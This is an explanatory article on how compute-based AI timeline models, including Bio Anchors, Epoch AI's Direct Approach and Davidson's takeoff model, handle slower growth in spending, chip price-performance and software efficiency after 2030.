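# How AI timeline models handle slower growth in computing power after 2030

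## What a compute-based timeline model calculates

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing most office work or replacing a company's programmers. Many of them start from computing power, because AI systems trained with more arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), have generally been more capable. A forecaster estimates how much computing power an ability requires, then projects when developers will have that much.

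Training compute, the number of operations used to train one AI model, becomes harder to project around 2030. It has grown several-fold every year in the 2020s, largely because companies have kept multiplying their spending. Spending cannot keep growing at that pace for long in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, so any timeline model that extends into the 2030s contains some explicit or implicit assumption about slower growth.

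Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an older essay from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, argues that AI forecasts should be based mainly on compute. Many researchers had expected progress to come from better theories of intelligence, but impressive results repeatedly came only once computing was cheap enough for simple methods to work. The essay expects data to limit progress less than compute does, because efficient training needs data to grow only about half as fast. It gives a 47% probability that transformative AI, meaning AI that automates enough labour to speed up economic growth greatly, comes before 2043. Its author acknowledges that the argument has a gap, because nobody has data on how AI performance is improving for most tasks in the economy.

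### The effective-compute product

Suppose a developer has spent S dollars on AI chips. Each inflation-adjusted dollar buys P operations per second, a measure called price-performance. If the developer uses a fraction f of the chips for one training run lasting T seconds, training compute is S × P × f × T. Chips run below their rated speed in practice, which a modeller can account for by lowering f. A model that starts from the cost of a single run can omit f and T, because that cost already reflects how many chips the run uses and for how long.

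Better methods add one more factor. Software efficiency, written A, is how many times less compute today's methods need than a reference year's methods for the same ability. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* from February 2026, explains it with a curve of ability against training compute: an innovation shifts the curve to the left, so the same ability costs less, or the same compute buys more ability. Multiplying training compute by A gives effective compute:

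effective compute = S × P × f × T × A

A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2024 counts as 10^27 FLOP in 2024 terms.

Because the quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. If spending grows 2x a year, price-performance 1.5x and software efficiency 3x, while the share and duration stay constant, effective compute grows 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9x a year. Forecasters mostly work in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so the growth is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.48, or about 0.95 orders of magnitude a year. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, or three orders of magnitude, is then 3.1 years away. If spending stops growing now and nothing else changes, the sum falls to 0.65 and the wait becomes 4.6 years. Losing about a third of the logarithmic growth therefore lengthens the wait by about half.

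The "share" of AI progress that comes from software is based on the same sum: it is the logarithm of yearly software progress divided by the sum of the logarithms of software progress and compute growth. The forecaster Eli Lifland, for example, put software progress at 6.3x a year and compute growth at 4.5x, which gave a software share of 55%.

### From a growth path to a date

The 1,000x milestone above is a fixed compute requirement, which is the simplest way to turn a path into a date. But nobody knows the requirement for any interesting milestone, so a more careful modeller spreads probability over a range of requirements and calculates how much of it falls within the compute reached by each year. If each further order of magnitude has a 10% chance of being the one that suffices, a path rising 0.95 orders of magnitude a year adds nearly ten percentage points annually, while one rising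 0.3 adds three. A slowdown in 2030 therefore doesn't change the chances for the 2020s, but it spreads the remaining probability over many more years.

Other models leave out the requirement and extrapolate a measured trend in ability, usually the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, most often 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs the AI agent on each task six times, fits a logistic curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works unattended for two hours, since agents are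 typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also does not cover all two-hour jobs, because the tasks are tidy and automatically scored, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the codebase.

Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the frontier horizon on METR's current task suite doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days from 2023 on. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, which would take 2.5 years at the faster rate and 3.7 at the slower. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR warned in May 2026 that its suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the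 relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

That extrapolation does not include compute. To add a compute slowdown, the modeller has to decide how much of the past trend came from growing compute. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that software accounts for 46% of horizon growth and compute for the rest. If that estimate is right and software progress is somehow unaffected, holding training compute constant would lengthen a 131-day doubling time to about 285 days.

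Because so many inputs are uncertain, most modellers use a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each input from a distribution the modeller has chosen, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median forecast is the date by which the milestone has arrived in half of the draws. Tadepalli made 200,000 draws of six inputs to study a related question, whether AI doing software research could keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in hardware. It could in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli declines to call this figure a probability because the input ranges were picked to span the published evidence, and the same caution applies to a median arrival date. The results also depend on whether the inputs are drawn independently. If bad years for chip prices are also bad years for investment, a simulation that draws the two independently will underestimate how often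 very slow paths occur.

### Research with diminishing returns

The worked example let software efficiency grow 3x a year by decree. Many models instead calculate it from research effort, with an equation borrowed from the economics of growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

In a timeline model, A can stand for software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is research effort: human researchers, AI systems doing research, and in some versions the compute that experiments use. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β represents how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The proportional growth rate of efficiency, (dA/dt)/A, is R^λ / A^β, so with β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves that rate if research effort stays the same.

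If R stays constant, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If R grows steadily, software growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of R. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Tadepalli, using a slightly richer version of the equation, compares efficiency growth of about 2.5x a year with research staff growth of about 2.4x and gets a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Once AI systems do the research themselves, a return above 1 lets software progress accelerate itself, provided that people do not remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do. R may depend on chips, in which case slower hardware growth also slows the growth of A, after a delay.

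### Growth factors in late 2026

The three hardware figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. The software figure is Ho's best guess from February, with an 80% interval.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 0.70 | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips newly sold worldwide | 2.5x | 0.40 | since 2024 |
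| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49x | 0.17 | since 2023 |
| Software efficiency | about 10x (2x to 50x) | about 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | estimate of early 2026 |

The dashboard also shows the cost of frontier training runs rising 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by 1.49x for better chips gives 5.2x, close to the measured 5x, so the product formula fits recent data fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same 5x and calculates that five more years of growth at that rate would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger.

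The compute used to train individual frontier models has grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. This is possible while leading companies take a growing share of the supply and train for longer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so their combined share has room to grow by a factor of three to five. After that, as Epoch AI points out, their compute would grow at a rate much closer to that of total production.

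The 2.5x figure for total capacity is the growth in new sales. Epoch AI estimated that the installed stock grew faster, by about 3.3x a year from 2022, but that average includes 2023, when new sales grew roughly 6x. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Price-performance has grown unevenly. Epoch AI divides the rated computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted dollars spent on them. By this measure, price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The 49% figure is the trend across twelve quarters ending in late 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Extrapolating from either the slower or the faster period alone would produce a very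 different forecast for the 2030s.

Software efficiency is by far the least certain of the four numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one common scale, gives higher rates; Ho's compilation lists its direct observations as 2x to 400x, with a central value of 10x. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives about 1.6x for algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, because Ho counts better training data as part of software progress and thinks it may be the larger part.

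Software efficiency may not be separate from compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments at a small scale (10^15 FLOP) in which all the tested innovations together gave a gain of only 7.9x, whereas earlier work had put the decade's gain at 22,000x. The gap closes at large scale, mostly because of the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. On this account, part of the apparent software progress comes from old ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grow, and that part would fade if the runs stopped growing. Epoch AI's Ho finds the idea persuasive but notes that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

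Because software growth is uncertain, so is the effect of a hardware slowdown. If compute grows at 5x, it accounts for 70% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute when software grows at 2x, 41% when software grows at 10x, and 29% when software grows at 50x.

### Caps, tapers and plateaus

Forecasters use "slowdown" for several different growth paths. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year until 2030. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 3,100.

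A cap is an upper limit on some quantity, often spending as a share of GDP. Once spending reaches that share, it can grow only as fast as the economy, but chips keep improving. If they improve by 1.49x a year, training compute is still about seven times larger in 2035 than in 2030, ignoring economic growth. A taper is a gradual fall in the growth factor while the quantity keeps rising. If training compute grows by 4x, 3x, 2.5x, 2x and then 1.5x over the five years, it ends up 90 times larger. In a plateau, growth stops, and training compute is the same in 2035 as in 2030. Two forecasters who both assume a slowdown after 2030 can therefore differ by a factor of 90 in the computing power they expect five years later. Even in a plateau, effective compute keeps growing as long as software improves.

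The effect of a limit also depends on which quantity it applies to. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The trend would reach that limit around 2027. Because the limit applies only to duration, training compute would still grow by 3.6x a year instead of 5x, and developers could recover some of the lost growth by using more chips at once.

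Similarly, sales of computing power can plateau while the installed stock keeps growing. If a stock of 100 units gains 60 units every year and none are retired, sales are flat, but the stock grows to 160, 220 and 280. Its annual growth factor tapers from 1.6x to 1.4x to 1.3x. The growth factor for chip sales also fell after 2023, from 6x to 2.5x, but the industry sold more computing power in each year that followed.

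## Fixed caps on spending and hardware in the biological anchors model

The biological anchors model, often called Bio Anchors, is an early and influential timeline model that sets explicit limits on both spending and hardware. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that she had concentrated on the structure and that the numbers were still in flux. The model forecasts transformative AI, which Cotra defines as software that makes the economy grow about ten times faster (AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021).

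Cotra bases her estimates of the compute requirement on biology. Her central estimates start from the human brain, which she takes to perform about 10^15 operations per second. She assumes a system built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much. Training compute depends on how long the system has to act before it gets useful feedback. If one second is enough, training takes around 10^30 FLOP. If it takes decades, the figure is about a billion times higher. Other estimates use the information in the human genome, the computation in one human upbringing (about 10^24 FLOP), and the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution (about 10^41 FLOP). Together, the estimates give a distribution from roughly 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Because the distribution is so wide, each further order of magnitude of affordable compute raises the probability of having enough by only a few percentage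 points on average, and the forecast depends on growth that continues for decades.

### Spending, chip prices and software

Cotra projects spending, price-performance and software to estimate how much compute the best-funded developer could afford each year. Each has a starting value, a growth rate and a limit. She starts with the cost of a single run, so she measures price-performance as the total number of operations a dollar buys. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's values and quotes her reasons for them.

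The model assumes that the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion in 2020 dollars. When Cotra wrote, the most expensive published run had cost about $1 million. She guessed that companies had already completed unreleased runs costing two to eight times as much, and she thought an $80 million run was quite likely by the end of 2021. She based her 2040 estimate on how much a large technology company could raise. Such companies held $50–100 billion in cash, had market values about ten times as large, and could perhaps borrow up to half of their market value. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, which leaves about $100 billion for the run.

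Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra argues for a doubling time of two years, but Hadshar's comparison lists 2.5 years, which Cotra confirmed could represent growth from 2025 onwards.

Cotra bases the cap on spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government might spend 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. She raises this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, because transformative AI would probably be worth more. She assumes here that the whole project costs five times as much as the final training run, so the run can cost at most 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. In the model, that economy and the cap both grow 3% a year.

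For chips, the 2020 version starts at 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and sets a ceiling of 10^24. Rohin Shah's 2020 summary in the Alignment Newsletter puts the maximum improvement at a factor of 2 million, close to the factor of 2.5 million between the 2025 figure and the ceiling. Improvement on that scale would probably depend on new technologies such as optical or reversible computing. Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts and considered these forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". Cotra found them plausible only until about 2040.

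In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Her reference chip, Nvidia's V100, had a successor two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid only a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of their chips' rated speed, not the third she had assumed. She kept the same halving time for the price of computation. After a fall in technology shares, she also thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was slightly less likely than before.

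Cotra spent the least time on software. Hernandez and Brown had found in 2020 that the compute required to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built yet. She capped total improvement at one to five orders of magnitude, with higher caps for hypotheses that start from a higher compute requirement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later data contradicted this input more than any other, since the model assumed software improvement of about 1.3x a year and the measured rate was 3x.

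Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter that the curves are mostly logistic on a logarithmic scale, so they rise steadily at first and then level off gradually as they approach these limits. Cotra's doubling time for spending is two or 2.5 years at the start of the period and lengthens as spending approaches the cap.

### When the limits bind

The dates are easier to calculate if spending grows at full speed until it meets the cap. With frontier GDP near $23 trillion in 2025, 1% is $230 billion. Spending in billions of dollars is 2^(t/2) after t years, and the cap is 230 × 1.03^t. They are equal when

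t = ln 230 / (0.347 − 0.030) ≈ 17 years

Spending therefore reaches the cap around 2042, when a single run costs about $380 billion. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches the cap around 2047. Price-performance reaches its ceiling in 2078, after about 21 doublings over 53 years. From the corrected starting point of 2022, it would reach the ceiling in 2070.

| Period | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Training compute | Orders of magnitude per year |
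|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2042 | 1.41x | 1.32x | 1.87x | 0.27 |
| 2042–2078 | 1.03x | 1.32x | 1.36x | 0.13 |
| after 2078 | 1.03x | 1.00x | 1.03x | 0.01 |

Once spending reaches its cap, the logarithmic growth rate of training compute halves, so a tenfold increase takes 7.5 years instead of 3.7. Software progress offsets the slowdown a little. If the compute requirement also halves every three years, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.71 a year, down from 2.35. Better chips alone still multiply training compute by more than 20,000 between 2042 and 2078. Growth nearly stops only when hardware reaches its own ceiling.

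The model has no break in compute growth around 2030. The largest training run that year costs $5.7 billion, or about 0.02% of GDP, and the cap would have to be nearly fifty times lower to bind so early. The smooth curve could bring some of the slowdown forward. Under one simple rule, in which the logarithmic growth rate falls in proportion to the logarithmic distance left to the cap, spending growth in 2030 would be slightly lower, at 1.29x instead of 1.41x. Cotra's cap also reflects only what somebody would be willing to pay. In her model, buyers can get any quantity of chips at the going price, without waiting for factories, power stations or data centres to be built.

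Software is the only factor that can reach its limit in the 2030s. The lowest ceiling allows one order of magnitude of software progress, which means halving the compute needed for training about 3.3 times. At Cotra's rates, that takes 7 to 12 years. Under hypotheses with this ceiling, software progress counted from 2025 would end between about 2032 and 2037.

The date of the spending slowdown depends much more on how fast spending grows than on the level of the cap. Spending would reach a cap of 0.1% of GDP in 2035 and a cap of 10% in 2049, so a hundredfold difference in the cap moves the date by only 14 years. If spending started from the same $1 billion but grew 3.5x a year, as the cost of frontier training runs has recently done, it would reach 1% of GDP in 2029.

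Cotra's 2022 probabilities also reflect a slowdown around 2040. She moved her median from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she now thought that automating AI research would be enough to set off the transformation. She gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The chance of it arriving in a given year therefore averages almost 4 percentage points just before 2040 and only 1 point in the decade after. When readers asked about the steep drop, Cotra answered that the spending boom could not last if it failed to produce transformative AI, because by the 2040s or 2050s training runs would already cost tens of billions of dollars and companies would find it hard to keep increasing their spending quickly. One reader agreed that growth would slow but pointed out that her figures only make sense if she is quite sure it will slow right around 2040, since uncertainty about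 the date should make the forecast smoother.

### Objections to the inputs

Matthew Barnett, who later helped develop the framework behind Epoch AI's model, made this point more generally in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022). Cotra uses a very wide distribution for the compute requirement but a single number for each supply input. The final forecast therefore leaves out her uncertainty about spending, chip prices and software, and looks more precise than it should. In the cap calculation, for example, if the doubling time of spending could be anything from 1.5 to 3 years, the cap could bind at any time from 2038 to 2052.

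Barnett concluded that the model should hardly narrow anyone's uncertainty about timelines, and that a corrected forecast would be wider and later. A commenter replied that wider inputs make both early and late arrival more likely, so the first correction should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. This seems right, because spreading out the growth rates should not delay the forecast unless the new distributions also have slower averages. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, also thought that the single values made the model overconfident, but he expected faster software progress than Cotra did.

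Barnett argues for a later forecast because he thinks chip prices will probably fall more slowly than Cotra assumes. He cites a Median Group estimate that prices had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he blames the slowdown mainly on the end of Dennard scaling, the old pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power. Cotra knew about the slower trend but chose a halving time of 2.5 years, partly because faster improvement had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology, and partly because Nvidia's newest chip was a large step forward. Barnett finds both reasons weak. He gives a 20% probability to a lasting acceleration and 80% to Cotra's hardware milestones being too optimistic.

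A slower fall in the price of computation reduces growth in training compute more after spending reaches its cap than before. If the price halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, training compute grows 13% less on a logarithmic scale until 2042 and 26% less afterwards, because chip improvements then provide nearly all of the growth. Hardware reaches its ceiling in 2099 instead of 2078.

This affects a conclusion that Holden Karnofsky, then also at Open Philanthropy, drew from the model. He expected this century to bring enough compute for even the most demanding estimates, including the one based on evolution. On Cotra's main assumptions, training compute reaches 10^36 FLOP in 2078, and five orders of magnitude of software progress make that equivalent to 10^41, which is just about enough for the evolution estimate. Barnett points out that this result depends on rapidly falling chip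 prices, and that under Cotra's own conservative assumptions compute does not get very close to the evolution estimate by 2100.

Several readers questioned whether general price trends are the right evidence, because specialised chips, lower numerical precision and better networking can bring down the price of AI training faster than that of computing as a whole, at least for a decade or so. *Trends in GPU price-performance* partly supports them. Across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, which is Cotra's figure. It doubled every 2.07 years for processors commonly used in AI research and every 2.95 years for the top models. Barnett's 3.5 years therefore looks too slow as a description of the past, though fifteen years of data are not enough to establish the rate for the next fifty.

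A commenter from the semiconductor industry raised a different concern, which supports Barnett. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost all of world GDP by about 2080. Past improvements in price-performance may therefore have depended on factory investment growing faster than the economy. Another reader replied that newer factories also produce much more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, and that companies could build smaller factories if money ran short. The industry commenter thought smaller factories would produce far less for their cost, because some machines cannot be scaled down. This problem cannot arise in Cotra's model, because chip prices keep falling at the same rate after spending reaches its cap.

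Shah objected to the spending forecast, writing in the Alignment Newsletter that Cotra's figures felt closer to an upper bound on what companies might spend than to a prediction. If a project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 implies a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's yearly research budget at the time.

### Inputs from the 2022 forecasting tournament

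The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected far less spending than even Shah did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Three questions, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model for Hadshar to put the answers into it.

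| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
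| by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Hadshar calculates a median arrival date of about 2090 from the superforecasters' inputs, compared with the median of 2050 that Cotra gave in 2020. Spending growth accounts for more of the gap than any other input compared, followed by the halving time of chip prices.

Cotra's caps don't contribute to this difference. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050, and at that pace spending would not reach 1% of GDP until late in the 22nd century. Hardware would not reach its ceiling before 2100 either. In their forecast, training compute grows about 1.3x a year from the start, which is slower than in Cotra's model after spending reaches its cap.

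Cotra first estimated how much a company or government could eventually spend, then worked out how fast spending would have to grow to get there. Many superforecasters instead started from the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. They argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would limit the size of language models. Some also expected future AI to consist of many smaller parts, so that total spending could rise a lot while individual training runs stayed small.

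By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run to date was above the $35 million that the superforecasters had expected for the end of 2024, but less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra had forecast for 2025. Both Cotra and the superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' early miss on spending is a good reason to distrust their 8.4-year doubling time, which Hadshar inferred from their 2024 and 2050 forecasts.

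Some of the other differences come from what the tournament asked. It asked for the retail price of a widely used chip, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. The tournament's software question covered only image recognition and only the years to 2030. Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' projected software progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the adjustment Cotra had made for narrow benchmarks, and found that this changed the results little.

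With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median answer in a survey after the tournament was 3.75%, so the model's 2090 date does not reflect what they believed. They presumably rejected other parts of the model, perhaps including the distribution of compute requirements, which the tournament did not ask about. That distribution also determines how much any of these inputs matter. Hadshar notes that if the requirement is low enough, transformative AI could arrive very early even with the slow growth the superforecasters predicted.

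### Investment and hardware in the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model caps spending, as Cotra's does, but draws both the cap and the growth rate from distributions, which addresses Barnett's first objection. Its compute requirement comes from the Direct Approach, which extrapolates how quickly language models' text is becoming indistinguishable from human experts' writing.

Investment in the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023. Epoch AI bases the growth in investment on Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* (2023), which found that training costs had grown about 3.1x a year across all systems in its data but only 1.6x a year for the large-scale ones. Epoch AI first followed the trend for the largest runs and assumed growth of 34–91% a year. In October 2023 it decided that the trend for all significant runs was a better basis and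 raised the range to 146–246%, or roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year. The technical appendix still lists the slower rate.

The cap is a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46% and a median of about 0.14%. With world product at $117 trillion in 2023, the median cap is about $165 billion. Investment approaches it according to the formula

I = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

where S is what spending would be if the trend continued without limit and L is the cap in that year. When S is small compared with L, investment is almost equal to S. When the trend reaches the cap, actual investment is 63% of the cap. Suppose the trend grows 3x a year and the cap stays constant. As the trend climbs from a ninth of the cap to nine times the cap, the yearly growth factor of investment is first 2.7x, then 2.2x, 1.5x and 1.05x. So the slowdown is a taper, but most of it takes place within about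 three years.

In typical simulations, the slowdown comes around 2030, when spending that starts at $61 million and grows 3x a year reaches the median cap. The cap's 80% interval runs from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, a factor of about 100, but this only moves the date between 2028 and 2033. Under the slower growth that Epoch AI assumed before October 2023, spending would reach the median cap around 2040, so the choice of which past training runs to extrapolate shifts the slowdown by about a decade.

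Cottier's own forecast is close to Cotra's later date of 2042. He projected that spending on one run would reach $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP at the time he wrote, in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Cottier had lowered his growth rate partly in response to Cotra's argument that spending must eventually slow.

After investment levels off, hardware continues to improve. Epoch AI takes a projection of the speed of top graphics processors and adds gains from specialisation, such as lower precision and better use of memory. In the median case, these gains are 1.26x a year until they reach a limit of 250x in total, around 2046. The limit is estimated from Google's first AI chips, which ran about 15 to 30 times faster than ordinary graphics processors of the time, and from later versions, which gained another order of magnitude.

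The model calculates operations per dollar by multiplying a processor's speed by its useful life and dividing by an assumed price of $5,000. The useful life depends on how fast newer hardware makes a processor obsolete, and is three years if hardware improves 30% a year but twelve if improvement stops. A hardware slowdown therefore partly offsets itself, because each processor stays useful for up to four times as long, an effect that Cotra's model does not include.

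With these inputs, Epoch AI obtained a median date of 2029 and probabilities of 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability rises by about eight percentage points a year before 2030 and by 1.4 points a year over the following two decades. The rise slows partly because of the shape of the requirement distribution, as the most likely requirements have already been passed by then, and partly because rapid investment growth ends. Epoch AI does not present the figures as its overall view. It cautions that models that extrapolate each input separately can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines, compared with models that calculate investment from the economic forces behind it.

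## Investment decided inside the model: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

In Cotra's model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, the modeller sets the path of spending in advance. If AI began doing a tenth of the world's office work in 2031, the profits would not increase spending on chips in either model. Economic models add this feedback by making investment endogenous, which means they calculate it from other quantities, such as how much work AI can do. Compute growth after 2030 can then speed up or slow down, depending on how useful AI has become.

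Two models of this kind are the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published at Open Philanthropy in 2023, and GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025. They differ mainly in how investors behave. In Davidson's model, investors raise their spending only once AI can do a noticeable share of the world's work. In GATE, a single planner knows from the start how valuable AI will become and invests in it in advance.

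### The feedback loop in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) takes its compute requirements from Cotra and adds an earlier milestone. The final milestone is AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. The earlier one is AI that could automate 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020, which would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. "Could" means that companies would profit from the change, would need no more than a year to complete it, and would have enough chips to run the AI.

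Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 methods, full automation takes 10^36 FLOP and 20% automation takes 10^32. The gap of four orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

In each time step, the model goes through the same sequence:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
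2. From that figure it works out which share of tasks AI can perform.
3. AI takes over those tasks in three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. Workers move to the tasks that remain.
4. Higher production raises GDP, which pays for more chips and equipment. More hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and more software research raises software efficiency.
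5. The next step starts from these higher values, so the next training run is larger and AI can perform more tasks.

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the production functions for the three activities have the same form and combine capital, labour and effective compute. Population growth and general productivity come from outside the loop.

In research, the effects of human investment and AI automation multiply. If human investment doubles the input to hardware research and automation doubles it again, the total input is four times as large. Higher GDP also directly raises spending. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster.

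### How unautomated tasks limit the gains

The strength of this loop depends on how much the tasks AI cannot do hold back everything else. Both models represent this with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, a standard formula in economics for combining many inputs into one output:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here T_i is the amount of work done on task i, and the integral averages over all tasks. The parameter ρ determines how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If ρ were 1, output would be the plain average, and extra work on one task could fully offset a shortage on another. When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks affect output most. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, and GATE uses −0.65.

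Suppose there are two equally important tasks and people do one unit of each. If AI then does 100 units of the first task, output with ρ = −0.5 rises only 3.3-fold, and even an unlimited amount would raise it fourfold at most. If the workers freed from the first task all move to the second, they double the amount of the second task done, and the maximum becomes eightfold. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the rest, and by at most 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

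| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum, ρ = −0.5 | Maximum, ρ = −0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x | 1.8x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x | 5.8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x | 34x |
| 90% | 10x | 1,000x | 345x |

Most of the output gain from automation comes after many tasks are already automated. Automating the first 20% of tasks at most doubles output, while going from 50% to 75% can multiply it by another factor of eight. Early automation therefore does little to offset a compute slowdown.

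The table leaves out machines and equipment. In the full model, some tasks need them, and neither people nor AI can replace them. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce input is computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips can also slow the development of better methods.

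### Wake-up and the limits on spending

Davidson expects investors to increase spending faster once they recognise what AI is worth. He calls this moment "wake-up" and places it at the point when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Based on his figures for world labour income, that work is worth about $3 trillion a year.

Before wake-up, investment grows by about 4% a year in hardware research and about 20% in software research. Afterwards, the rates are 17% and 25%. Davidson bases the new rates partly on the growth of research spending in American defence and space programmes after the Second World War. Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every three years, an estimate based on recent chip sales, the time needed to build factories and wartime munitions production.

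Chip prices respond slowly to higher research spending because hardware progress depends on cumulative research. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. If annual research spending suddenly starts growing at 17% a year, cumulative spending grows at only 5% at first and takes about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore continues to double about every three years for some time after wake-up.

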